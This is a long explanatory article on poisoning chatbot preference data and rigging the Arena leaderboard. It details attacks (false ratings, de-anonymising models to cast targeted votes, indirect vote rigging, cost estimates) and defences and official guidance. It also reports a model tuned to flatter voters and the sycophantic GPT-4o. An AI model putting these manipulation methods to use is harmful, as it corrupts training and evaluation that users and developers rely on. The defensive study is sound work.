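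So the results for the invented animal probably wouldn't transfer to a system like Meta's, but a slight preference between familiar brands might. Han and colleagues found that hearts were especially common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, so a seller of consumer products would at least be working in an area where users often give them. Their reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It mostly learned about tone, so it might not have learned to favor a false claim that users rewarded, but it wouldn't have penalized one either.

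These details come from one experiment in 2025, and Meta may have changed its methods since. Other companies may discard ratings from new accounts, limit how many they accept from one person, or ignore conversations with strange requests. Hillel and colleagues couldn't evaluate such safeguards. They contacted the major providers about the weakness they had found.

### The search for a real case

There is no publicly documented case of an outsider deliberately changing a deployed AI assistant by rating its responses. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew shows that ratings can affect a leading chatbot, and users' heart reactions taught Meta's chatbot to say goodbye, but in both cases the ratings were sincere.

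The nearest case of deliberate manipulation involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and it soon began posting similar ones. Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch, when it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

Tay had no rating buttons, and people influenced it through what they wrote. Many of the worst tweets came from a feature that repeated users' words on request, which requires no learning. Others were replies to ordinary questions. According to PCWorld, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but didn't explain how the attack worked, so it isn't clear how much Tay had learned and how much it was repeating.

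The attack on Tay is better evidence of why people manipulate AI systems than of how they do it. Nobody needed to pay the attackers, who could see the result within minutes, show it to their friends and try something worse. False ratings don't normally bring such a quick reward, though they might in a product that learns continuously, such as Cursor's code editor.

The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence that nobody has used ratings to change a popular assistant conspicuously. Millions of people would have seen the result, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, and someone would probably have claimed credit. This absence is much weaker evidence against small changes, such as slightly more enthusiasm for one brand of headphones.

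Only the developer could trace such a change to its source, and it would have to look for suspicious ratings first. A developer could measure the risk by adding harmless false ratings to a copy of its training data, training a model on them and seeing what changed. Outsiders can run that experiment only on open models, and they have to guess how a commercial system collects and uses its feedback.

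## Public votes that rank chatbots

Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, turns the votes into a public ranking. Someone who casts false votes there can check whether their favourite has moved, whereas someone who leaves false ratings in ChatGPT never learns whether they changed anything. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. It offers more public evidence on dependence, access, gain and leverage together than any other system. The company behind it publishes its scoring method and some of its votes, and two research teams have used these to estimate how many false votes would change the ranking.

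### How blind votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, and two models answer it anonymously. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or leaves without voting, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking. The company tells visitors they can vote as many times as they like. Unlike Mercor's contractors, voters don't have to pass a background check or sign a contract.

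Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and puts them on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means the higher-scoring model should win 64% of the votes between the two, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. With a 10-point lead, the better model would get fewer than half of 1,000 votes nearly one time in five by chance.

A few votes can decide which chatbot ranks first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but if two votes separate the leaders, a few well-placed new ones could presumably reverse their order too. The researchers found similar results on nearly every platform they examined. The exception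 was the MT-bench evaluation, where they had to remove 2.74% of the votes.

### What developers do with the votes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings as a measure of quality when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Developers can also use the votes to decide which model to release. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer can enter an unreleased model under a codename. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on it, gives the developer the results privately and takes the model down. A developer that tests several candidates this way can release the one with the highest score.

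Arena shares the conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models, and it publishes some voting results. False votes could therefore enter training as preference data. When Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70% in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

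Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would rise in the live ranking. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still gives developers a reason to train on the data. Developers don't publish how much of it they use.

### What a high place is worth

Arena's revenue shows that developers value its visitors' opinions. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of those opinions to developers and other businesses. The Next Web reported that the service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur.

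Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Reuters. They valued it at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026). Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as labelling firms such as Mercor and Scale AI. Arena's unpaid visitors provide judgements that developers would otherwise buy from paid raters.

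These sums don't show how much a developer gains by moving from third place to first, because Arena would charge the same fee for analysing a model's weaknesses if the model came last. A high place brings publicity and may attract customers and investors, but nobody has published an estimate of its value. Luca could isolate the value of half a star on Yelp, but a chatbot's rank is harder to value because it usually changes when a company launches a new model, and a better model would attract customers anyway.

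### How many false votes would move a model

Blind voting is Arena's first defence, because a manipulator who can't tell which model wrote an answer doesn't know which way to vote. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this defence is weak. They trained simple programs on the words in 22 models' answers. For most of the models, when the questions were well chosen, the programs could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether that model had written an answer.

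The researchers then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million of the site's past votes. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time. It voted for or against the model when it seemed to be present and abstained otherwise. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 comparisons, which Arena calls battles.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Battles entered |
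|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of Huang and colleagues' results fit their summary that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236, and lowering the third-placed model to fourth took 3,125. The third-placed model already had 77,509 votes, far more than its neighbours, and many honest votes make a score harder to move. Moving models near the bottom took only about 30% as many false votes as moving those near the top.

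The 3,127 votes that took the fifth-placed model to the top equal about 0.18% of the 1.7 million votes in the dataset, but 6.6% of the votes that model had received. The lowest-ranked model's 381 false votes equal nearly 16% of its total.

The number of battles is a bigger obstacle than the number of votes. If the site draws evenly from 129 models, any given model appears in about one battle in 65, and the attacker has to go through the others to reach it. At one battle a minute, 206,000 battles would take a person working full time about 20 months. Even the 24,000 battles needed at the bottom of the ranking would take 10 weeks. This attack requires bots or a large group of people.

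A manipulator would find it easier to promote a newly launched model. Arena shows new models more often, so the manipulator would wait less time for one to appear, and a new model has few honest votes to outweigh. The launch is also when its developer most wants a good score to announce.

### Influencing a model without voting on it

An attacker can raise a model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a battle. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works because Bradley-Terry scores all depend on one another. If a rival sits just above the target model, votes that make the rival lose to other models lower its score, and the target can overtake it without appearing in any of those battles. Votes between two other models can also help, because a change in their scores alters how much credit the rival and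 the target get for beating them. An attacker can therefore use nearly every battle, instead of only the one in 65 that includes the target.

Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, treating 90% as the existing record and the other 10% as honest votes cast during the attack. In one demonstration, about 27,000 new votes in the normal pattern moved Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, up one place, while their method moved it up 15.

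Their main result is that a few hundred new votes can raise a model's rank. They count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, whereas Huang and colleagues count only battles in which the attacker thinks the target is present. Their few hundred votes should therefore be compared with the 10,000 or more battles in the table, not with the 126 votes. One person could enter 500 battles in a little over eight hours.

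This attacker has to recognise every model, not just one, and a wrong guess can send a vote in the wrong direction. The most precise version of the method also requires the full voting record, though another version uses only the public scores. The gain also depends on the target, since a model in a crowded part of the ranking can pass several others with a small rise in its score, while one with a wide gap above it may not move up at all.

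Both teams ran their simulations offline and did not alter the live ranking. Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did so a month later.

### The cost of an attack and Arena's defences

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack by adding three items:

cost = accounts × price per account + battles × cost per battle + cost of recognising the target

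Without any defences, someone could run the whole attack from one account at almost no cost per battle. The only significant expense would be a program for recognising models, which cost the researchers $440. They point out that Arena has always had some defences, so the $440 figure applies only to an unprotected site.

Defences raise the first two costs. If Arena limited each account to 100 battles, 45,000 battles would require 450 accounts. The site could also ignore votes on questions that someone has asked before. An attacker would then have to prepare the program for each new question, which the researchers estimate would cost about $2.20 per question. Moving the second-placed model to first would cost about $99,000 in preparation, and moving the fifth-placed one there would cost about $453,000.

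This defence is much weaker against the more efficient attack. At $2.20 a question, 500 battles would cost $1,100, although recognising every model would probably cost more than recognising one.

A model's developer could avoid most of this expense. It could recognise the model's answers by checking them against its records, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. The company with the most to gain from promoting a model could therefore do so most cheaply. Attacking a competitor's model would be harder, because the company wouldn't have the competitor's records.

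Before working with Huang and colleagues, Arena used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how fast people could vote, and checked for malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. During the collaboration, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Logins make each extra account more expensive, but the researchers warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

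They also designed a statistical check that calculates how likely an honest voter would be to make a given series of choices, and flags anyone whose series is too improbable. The researchers set the threshold so that it should flag about 1% of honest voters, or about 1,000 on a site with 100,000 of them.

The check caught simulated attackers who promoted their target and voted at random in all other battles. Attackers who followed the public ranking in those other battles easily evaded it. Arena could detect them by publishing slightly altered scores, since anyone who copied the scores would repeat the errors. Larger alterations made detection easier, but large ones also showed honest visitors the wrong order. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hired many real people to vote.

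Min and colleagues tested several defences of their own and concluded that Arena needs stronger ones. The company's current defences are unclear. Its April 2026 rules cover how it chooses models for battles and when it publishes a score, but they don't mention bots or false votes. It may prefer not to reveal its checks to people trying to manipulate the votes.

When Huang and colleagues published their paper in early 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. No case seems to have become public since. As with chatbot ratings, the lack of known cases is better evidence against a conspicuous attack than against a small one that, for example, moves a chatbot from fifth place to fourth. Arena also sells its visitors' judgements, which gives it a commercial reason to deal with any manipulation it finds without publicizing it.

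Fear of exposure may protect the ranking better than the price of votes does. Suppose first place would bring a large developer $5 million in extra business, the votes would cost $100,000, and a scandal would cost $50 million. Even if the votes were certain to work, the attempt would be profitable on average only if the chance of exposure were below about 10%. The developer would need employees to arrange the votes, and any of them could reveal the scheme.

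### Developers who win honest votes

A developer can also raise its rank by choosing or training a model to suit Arena's visitors. This can make the ranking misleading in much the same way as preference poisoning, but it isn't poisoning because nobody misreports a preference.

Singh and colleagues examined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They accused Arena of letting a few favoured companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 versions on the site in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

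Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically shifts a measured score by 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, enough for a predicted 53% of the votes against an identical model. If the versions differ in quality, the winner will probably be one of the better ones, but its score will still tend to be too high.

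Arena disputed most of the charges. It said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that large companies test more models because they build more. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It said the larger figure of over 100 points came from a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores. Eleven points correspond to 51.6% of the votes against an equally good model. That is a small advantage, but it could matter on launch day, when reporters look at the ranking before new votes arrive.

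The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8%, saying the correct figure was 40.9%. Much of that dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers release only the trained weights, for a total of 38.6%.

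Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer that had entered its own models. The Decoder noted that the practices they criticised may have put Cohere at a particular disadvantage. Arena answered that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Arena had its own reputation to protect, so its estimate of 11 points deserves the same caution as its critics' simulation.

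Arena has since changed some of its rules. If it tested a model privately before release, it now labels the score preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to ban withdrawing scores and strictly limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three.

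The Llama 4 episode involved training as well as selection. According to Surge AI, a labelling firm, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to do well on Arena. When someone asked this version the time, it replied with bold text, bullet points and emojis but avoided the question. Singh and colleagues complained that nothing guaranteed that the ranked version was the one the public could use. Arena now requires developers who want a model ranked before release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model, and it removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs.

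Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge competes with Arena for customers, and even trained raters normally disagree to some extent. But the Maverick version exploited the same weakness in people's judgements as the sycophantic GPT-4o. Arena's adjustment, called style control, is meant to separate the effect of an answer's presentation from that of its content.

For a large developer, these methods are safer than false votes. Private testing is within Arena's rules, may reveal a better model, and carries little risk of scandal. Outsiders were able to count 27 versions that Meta entered, and Meta faced only criticism. A small company with one model to submit has fewer chances to benefit from selection, so false votes would help it comparatively more. An investor or enthusiast who wants a particular model to rise can't test or tune it.

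## Detecting false feedback and making it pay less

Wu and colleagues think false labels would probably go unnoticed, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against. Detection can weaken the motive to manipulate by making manipulation unprofitable. A developer who spots and discards a false rating lowers the manipulator's chance of success, and can also penalize the manipulator by identifying them publicly.

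The headphone seller in the earlier example made an average profit of $1,000. That profit disappears if the chance of success falls from 5% to 3%, or if the risk of a scandal doubles from 2% to 4%, so a developer can discourage most manipulators without catching all of them. But quietly discarding the ratings lowers only the chance of success. A seller who fails this way loses only the $500 spent on ratings and can try again.

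### What a developer can check

Nobody can prove that a rater who claims to like long answers really prefers short ones, but many of the answers that raters judge make claims that can be checked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels because honest raters often prefer a fluent wrong answer, and the same remedies would work against dishonest raters. A developer facing the attacks that Hillel and colleagues simulated wouldn't need to know whether the rater was lying. It could check the invented animal against reference works and the financial news against market data, and run a security scanner over the code.

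These checks also make mistakes. Suppose 200 of 100,000 highly rated answers contain planted falsehoods, and an automatic fact-checker catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the accurate answers. It flags 180 planted answers and 1,996 accurate ones. Discarding every flagged answer removes about 2% of the accurate answers and leaves only 20 planted ones. Banning the users who rated the flagged answers highly would be much worse, since more than nine in ten of them did nothing wrong.

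Fact-checking does little against a rater who favours one brand of headphones among equally accurate answers. A developer can instead check the rater's record, for example by asking the same question twice and removing people whose answers don't match. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings aren't preferences, because people answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot, or understand the question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

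A developer that screens raters for consistency may change the data more than an attacker would. It may also miss the attacker, since someone who always picks the same brand is consistent.

Anthropic was less strict with raters in its early work on RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company's researchers reported in 2022 that they hadn't filtered raters by how often they agreed, and had banned only a few who provided very poor data. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That policy keeps honest raters with unusual tastes, but also any manipulator whose work looks competent.

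### Several votes on the same answers

If several people judge the same pair of answers, honest raters can outvote a dishonest one. Suppose 6% of raters are malicious and the honest ones all agree. With one vote on each pair, 6% of the labels are false. With five votes and a majority rule, the label is false only if at least three of the five raters are malicious. If m is the malicious share, the chance of that is

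10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵

For m = 0.06 this comes to about 0.2%, or one label in 500.

Majority voting works much less well when honest raters disagree. Suppose they split 60 to 40 between two answers. Without malicious raters, the less popular answer wins 31.7% of five-person votes by chance. If 6% of raters are malicious and all choose the less popular answer, the chance that any given rater chooses it rises to 43.6% (0.94 × 0.4 + 0.06), and it wins 38.1% of five-person votes.

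Collecting more votes on each pair makes the less popular answer less likely to win, with or without attackers, but widens the gap between the two probabilities. With 25 votes on each pair, the less popular answer wins about 15% of the time without attackers and 26% with them. If honest raters split more closely than about 53 to 47, the 6% of raters who are malicious can reverse the majority, and more votes then make the wrong result more likely. Splits this close are common on questions that interest advertisers, such as which of two good products a chatbot should recommend.

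These figures also assume that malicious raters are spread evenly across the work. Six malicious people among 10,000 contractors make up 0.06% of the workforce. But if all six are among the pool's 20 tax lawyers, and five of those lawyers chosen at random judge each pair of answers about tax, the malicious ones will have a majority on about 13% of the pairs.

Five votes cost five times as much as one, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between well-checked labels on a few answers and single labels on many. It can save money by asking for extra votes only on subjects that manipulators are likely to target. The method seldom works with ordinary users, because each sees answers to their own question, so nobody else judges the same pair.

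### Scoring users and limiting accounts

Labelling firms can also mix in test questions with known answers, but a developer can't easily do that with its users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the developer doesn't choose what users ask and can't make them rate the same thing twice. They propose showing each user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Someone who reads carefully will choose the stronger model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random.

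They describe each user by an attentiveness score, a, which runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention:

chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + a × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a careless one picks it in about 25. The developer estimates each user's score from these counts and drops the least attentive users.

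Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model standing in for human judgement. They then trained a language model with DPO. Dropping the bottom 20% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by between one and six percentage points. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and the win rate stayed at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

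The simulated users were careless rather than malicious, and a selective liar would be much harder to find. Suppose a manipulator rates 45 of 50 comparisons honestly and uses the other five to favour a brand, regardless of which model wrote the answer. They would pick the stronger model about 36 times, compared with 37 for an honest user. Chance typically moves the count by three, so the manipulator would keep a high score. The method also gives honest users a weaker model's answer every time the company tests them.

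A developer can make false ratings less profitable without detecting them by limiting how many ratings count from each account. Suppose the headphone seller's plan needs 200 false ratings, and the developer counts at most five from each account. The seller then needs 40 accounts instead of one. If each extra account costs $25 to set up, the seller's costs rise by $975 and the expected profit falls from $1,000 to $25.

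The same limit would throw away most of the work of an honest person who carefully rates hundreds of answers. A developer could reduce this loss by applying the limit to each subject separately. Someone who rates answers about cooking, tax and travel would then keep most of their influence, while someone who rates only answers about headphones would not.

Identity checks, like Arena's logins, make extra accounts more expensive. But a seller can get around them by renting verified accounts, as people do for Outlier, or by recruiting real customers, as Amazon sellers did for reviews. Some honest users will also stop giving feedback if they have to show a passport first.

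### Trusted comparisons and tests before release

A developer can also collect a small set of comparisons from people it trusts and check whether its users' ratings differ. The subtler the manipulation, the more trusted comparisons the developer needs. Suppose trusted raters prefer headphone A to headphone B 70% of the time. If false ratings have lowered that figure to 49% among users, about 20 trusted comparisons are usually enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If they have lowered it only to 65%, the developer needs roughly 340 comparisons for this pair of products alone.

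Even a clear difference between users' ratings and those of trusted raters may have an innocent explanation, because trusted raters are often employees or specialists whose tastes differ from the public's. If the developer always sides with the trusted raters, it has no reason to ask its users. The comparison is more useful for deciding which ratings to investigate than which to delete.

Trusted data can also help a developer judge individual entries. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes a method for spam filters that adds each example to the training data in turn and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. This would probably catch labels that make the model worse in general, but it would miss most of the attacks in the experiments on preference data, because they hardly changed accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

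The same limit applies to tests of the finished model. NIST notes that poisoning which damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard measurements. To find a narrow change, the developer needs a test for that change. For example, it could put 1,000 shopping questions to the old and new versions of a chatbot and count how often each recommends a brand. A rise from 10% to 14% would be hard to explain by chance.

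But the developer doesn't know in advance which brand to watch. If it watched 500 and investigated every change that would happen by chance only once in 100 tests, it would investigate about five innocent brands by chance alone, and others because they had released a better product or received more press. Staff would have to trace each change back to the ratings behind it, which they can do only if the developer has kept a record of who rated what.

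### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer can train in a way that limits the effect of false labels instead of finding them. Wu and colleagues tried four defences, none of which protected their language reward model, but researchers have since designed defences specifically for preference data.

The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) relies on the fact that, in a simplified model, flipping a comparison's label shifts DPO training by a fixed amount. The size of the shift depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the rater chose, so a developer can calculate it for every comparison before training without knowing which labels are false. The defence discards the K comparisons whose flips would shift training most, where K is the most flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps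 them but gives them less weight.

After this trimming, K flips can shift the average push by at most

K × s / (N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons and s is the largest push among those that remain. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and 50 flips. The 50 largest pushes average 1.5, and the largest of the rest is 0.5. Without the defence, the attacker could shift the average by up to 0.075 (50 × 1.5 / 1,000). With it, the limit is 0.026.

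The developer has also discarded 50 comparisons that may all have been honest. By the formula in the paper, discarding them could alone shift the average by as much as 0.1, which is more than the attack could have shifted it. The actual shift is much smaller if the discarded comparisons mostly agree with the rest, but the developer can't be sure that they do.

Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiments. They flipped 30% of 160,000 training comparisons and measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest pushes, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This was the best case for the defence, because the attacker had chosen exactly the labels that it removes.

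When an attacker chose which labels to flip in order to steer the model towards a target, adding trimming to a penalty for straying from the starting model brought a gain of only 9.3% over the penalty alone. The defence also needs a good estimate, K, of the number of flips. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if K is too high, the developer discards more honest data than necessary. In tests on three datasets, the methods that combined the penalty with trimming or reduced weights beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. This limits its use for popular chatbots, where developers are most likely to need it, because a manipulator would control far less than 20% of the ratings.

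Splitting the data provides a firmer guarantee on a smaller scale. The developer divides the preference data into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every word. Each false entry can corrupt only one model, so nine false entries leave at least 11 models that may outvote the corrupted ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests guarantees of this kind for DPO on models with one to four billion parameters. With one poisoned entry, the basic method's guarantee covered 20 to 26 tokens of an answer, perhaps a sentence, and it fell to eight tokens with more poisoned entries.

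Nine false entries is also a low limit, since Wu and colleagues needed about 90 flips and Hillel and colleagues mostly used 200 false ratings. Dividing the data more finely would raise the limit, but each model would learn from less data. A company would also have to run 20 models instead of one for every question, which would be very expensive for a popular chatbot.

Products that train continuously on live feedback, as Cursor does, face an attacker who can watch the model change and adjust the attack. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper limit on the harm this attacker could do. They assume the attacker knows as much as possible, including the full model after every update, but controls only a small, fixed share of the new entries. The developer then chooses training settings that keep this limit low without losing too much accuracy.

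If a running average of ratings moves 10% of the way towards each new rating, a false rating 10 points above the average raises it by a full point. If it moves only 1% of the way, the same rating raises it by 0.1 points, but the average also takes longer to reflect honest ratings. A patient attacker can still bias either average. If 5% of all ratings are always 10 points too high, both averages will settle about half a point too high.

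Bose and colleagues tested simple image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data under attack, and every attack they tried did less harm than the ceiling allowed. They also applied the method to a reward model that predicted how helpful or correct an answer was from a weighted sum of its features, and found that badly chosen settings made the model more vulnerable. They left deep networks, which include the reward models behind chatbots, to future work.

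Another defence for live training encourages the system to keep trying answers that look bad. False feedback can make a good answer score so poorly that the system stops offering it, so honest users can't correct the score. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, raises the system's estimates according to how far the attacker could have lowered them. The system then keeps testing the good answer until the attacker runs out of false ratings. The researchers prove that this works against any attacker with a limited budget, and that it changes nothing when there is no attack. But the developer has to know roughly how large the budget is, and users will see more bad answers while the system is testing.

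*SAFER* (2025) looks inside the reward model to find the preference entries that most affect how it judges safety. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. A developer can then remove or correct suspicious entries. An attacker could use the same method to choose which entries to corrupt, and the researchers did so themselves to demonstrate the weakness.

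### Rules that remove the reason to lie

All these defences assume that some people will lie. A different approach combines people's ratings in a way that makes lying useless. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want.

Suppose five people rate how formal a chatbot should be, from 1 to 10, and their true preferences are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. If the developer uses the mean, the result is 4.6. The person who wants 5 can report 7 instead, which raises the mean to exactly 5. If the developer uses the median, the result is 4. Reporting 7 or even 10 doesn't change it, because two ratings are still below 4 and two above. Reporting less than 4 would lower the median, so this person can't do better than reporting 5 truthfully.

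The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and two people who are insulted by it rate it 1, the median is 6 and the mean is 4. A developer that switched to medians to stop exaggeration would also discount extreme ratings that people had good reason to give.

Training a chatbot is more complicated than choosing one number, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods give raters a reason to lie. One of its examples has two raters and two possible answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and zero on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a combined value of 1 against 0.75.

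If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, answer A appears to be worth nothing to them, so its combined value falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater then gets an answer worth 0.75 to them instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets one worth nothing to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that in the worst case, a single rater who exaggerates about something nobody cares about can ruin the result for the whole group.

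Removing every incentive to give false feedback can leave the group much worse off. Any fully strategyproof method can provably do k times worse than the best possible result, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, the group might get only a tenth of the benefit that an honest process could have given it. The proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed person decide or choose between two fixed options. If one person decides, everyone who disagrees loses out, and if the options are fixed, both may be bad. This is a worst case, and a group whose members want similar things would lose much less.

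The researchers then show that developers can do better by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that person values each feature of an answer, and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible values. Leaving out some constants and the effect of which comparisons each rater saw, the results are

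gain from lying ≤ √(d / n)

loss compared with the best result ≤ √(d / k) + k√(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. To halve the limit on what a liar can gain, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from every rater. Adding raters makes the median more representative, but it also multiplies the second part of the loss. A developer that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant, or eight times as many in total.

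A labelling firm could collect hundreds of comparisons from each contractor, but most chatbot users rate an answer only occasionally, so the limit on their gain from lying would be too loose to be useful. The proof also assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's behaviour independently. In practice, features often affect one another. For example, a chatbot that gives shorter answers will usually give fewer warnings.

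Strategyproof rules don't stop fake accounts, because they assume each person reports once. In the example with ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the person who wants 5 could open two more accounts and report their true preference of 5 from each. The ratings would then be 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 9, raising the median from 4 to the 5 that person wanted.

These rules also don't change what a manipulator wants. A headphone seller who says the chatbot should always recommend the seller's brand is reporting a sincere preference. The median prevents the seller from gaining more by exaggerating, but enough sellers or paid raters could still move the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their strategic raters, who want a model that suits them, from the adversarial corruption that other researchers study.

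Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications, and someone who wants false ratings could easily offer raters more to lie. A contractor who earns a 50-cent bonus for an honest rating will still lie for a seller who offers $5, unless the risk of losing the job outweighs the extra money.

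### What official guidance asks for

Security agencies have recognised the problem in general terms. NIST says attackers might poison RLHF data because developers may deliberately collect it from many people. It recommends filtering the data, using training methods that tolerate false entries, and monitoring the model's performance, but warns that finding poisoned data in a large collection "may be very difficult". It also advises designers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, so that a bad output does limited harm. That advice suits a coding assistant, because a company can test its suggestions before using them, but it is less useful to a shopper who asks a chatbot which headphones to buy.

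In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI and other American and Australian agencies issued joint guidance (NSA, 2025) that treats maliciously modified data as one of three main risks to AI data. It recommends digital signatures, secure storage and records of where data came from. These measures would make it harder for a dishonest training platform or an intruder to change submitted ratings. They wouldn't reveal that a rater had lied, since a false rating can carry a valid signature. But if a developer found one manipulative rating, a record of who submitted each rating would help it remove the manipulator's other contributions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, not the companies that train chatbots.

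NIST is still preparing more specific rules. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlines a series of security controls, with separate volumes on generative AI and for AI developers. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for comment by June 2026, but in October the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had only the January outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for all AI.) NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, developers have no detailed controls from NIST for protecting their users' ratings.
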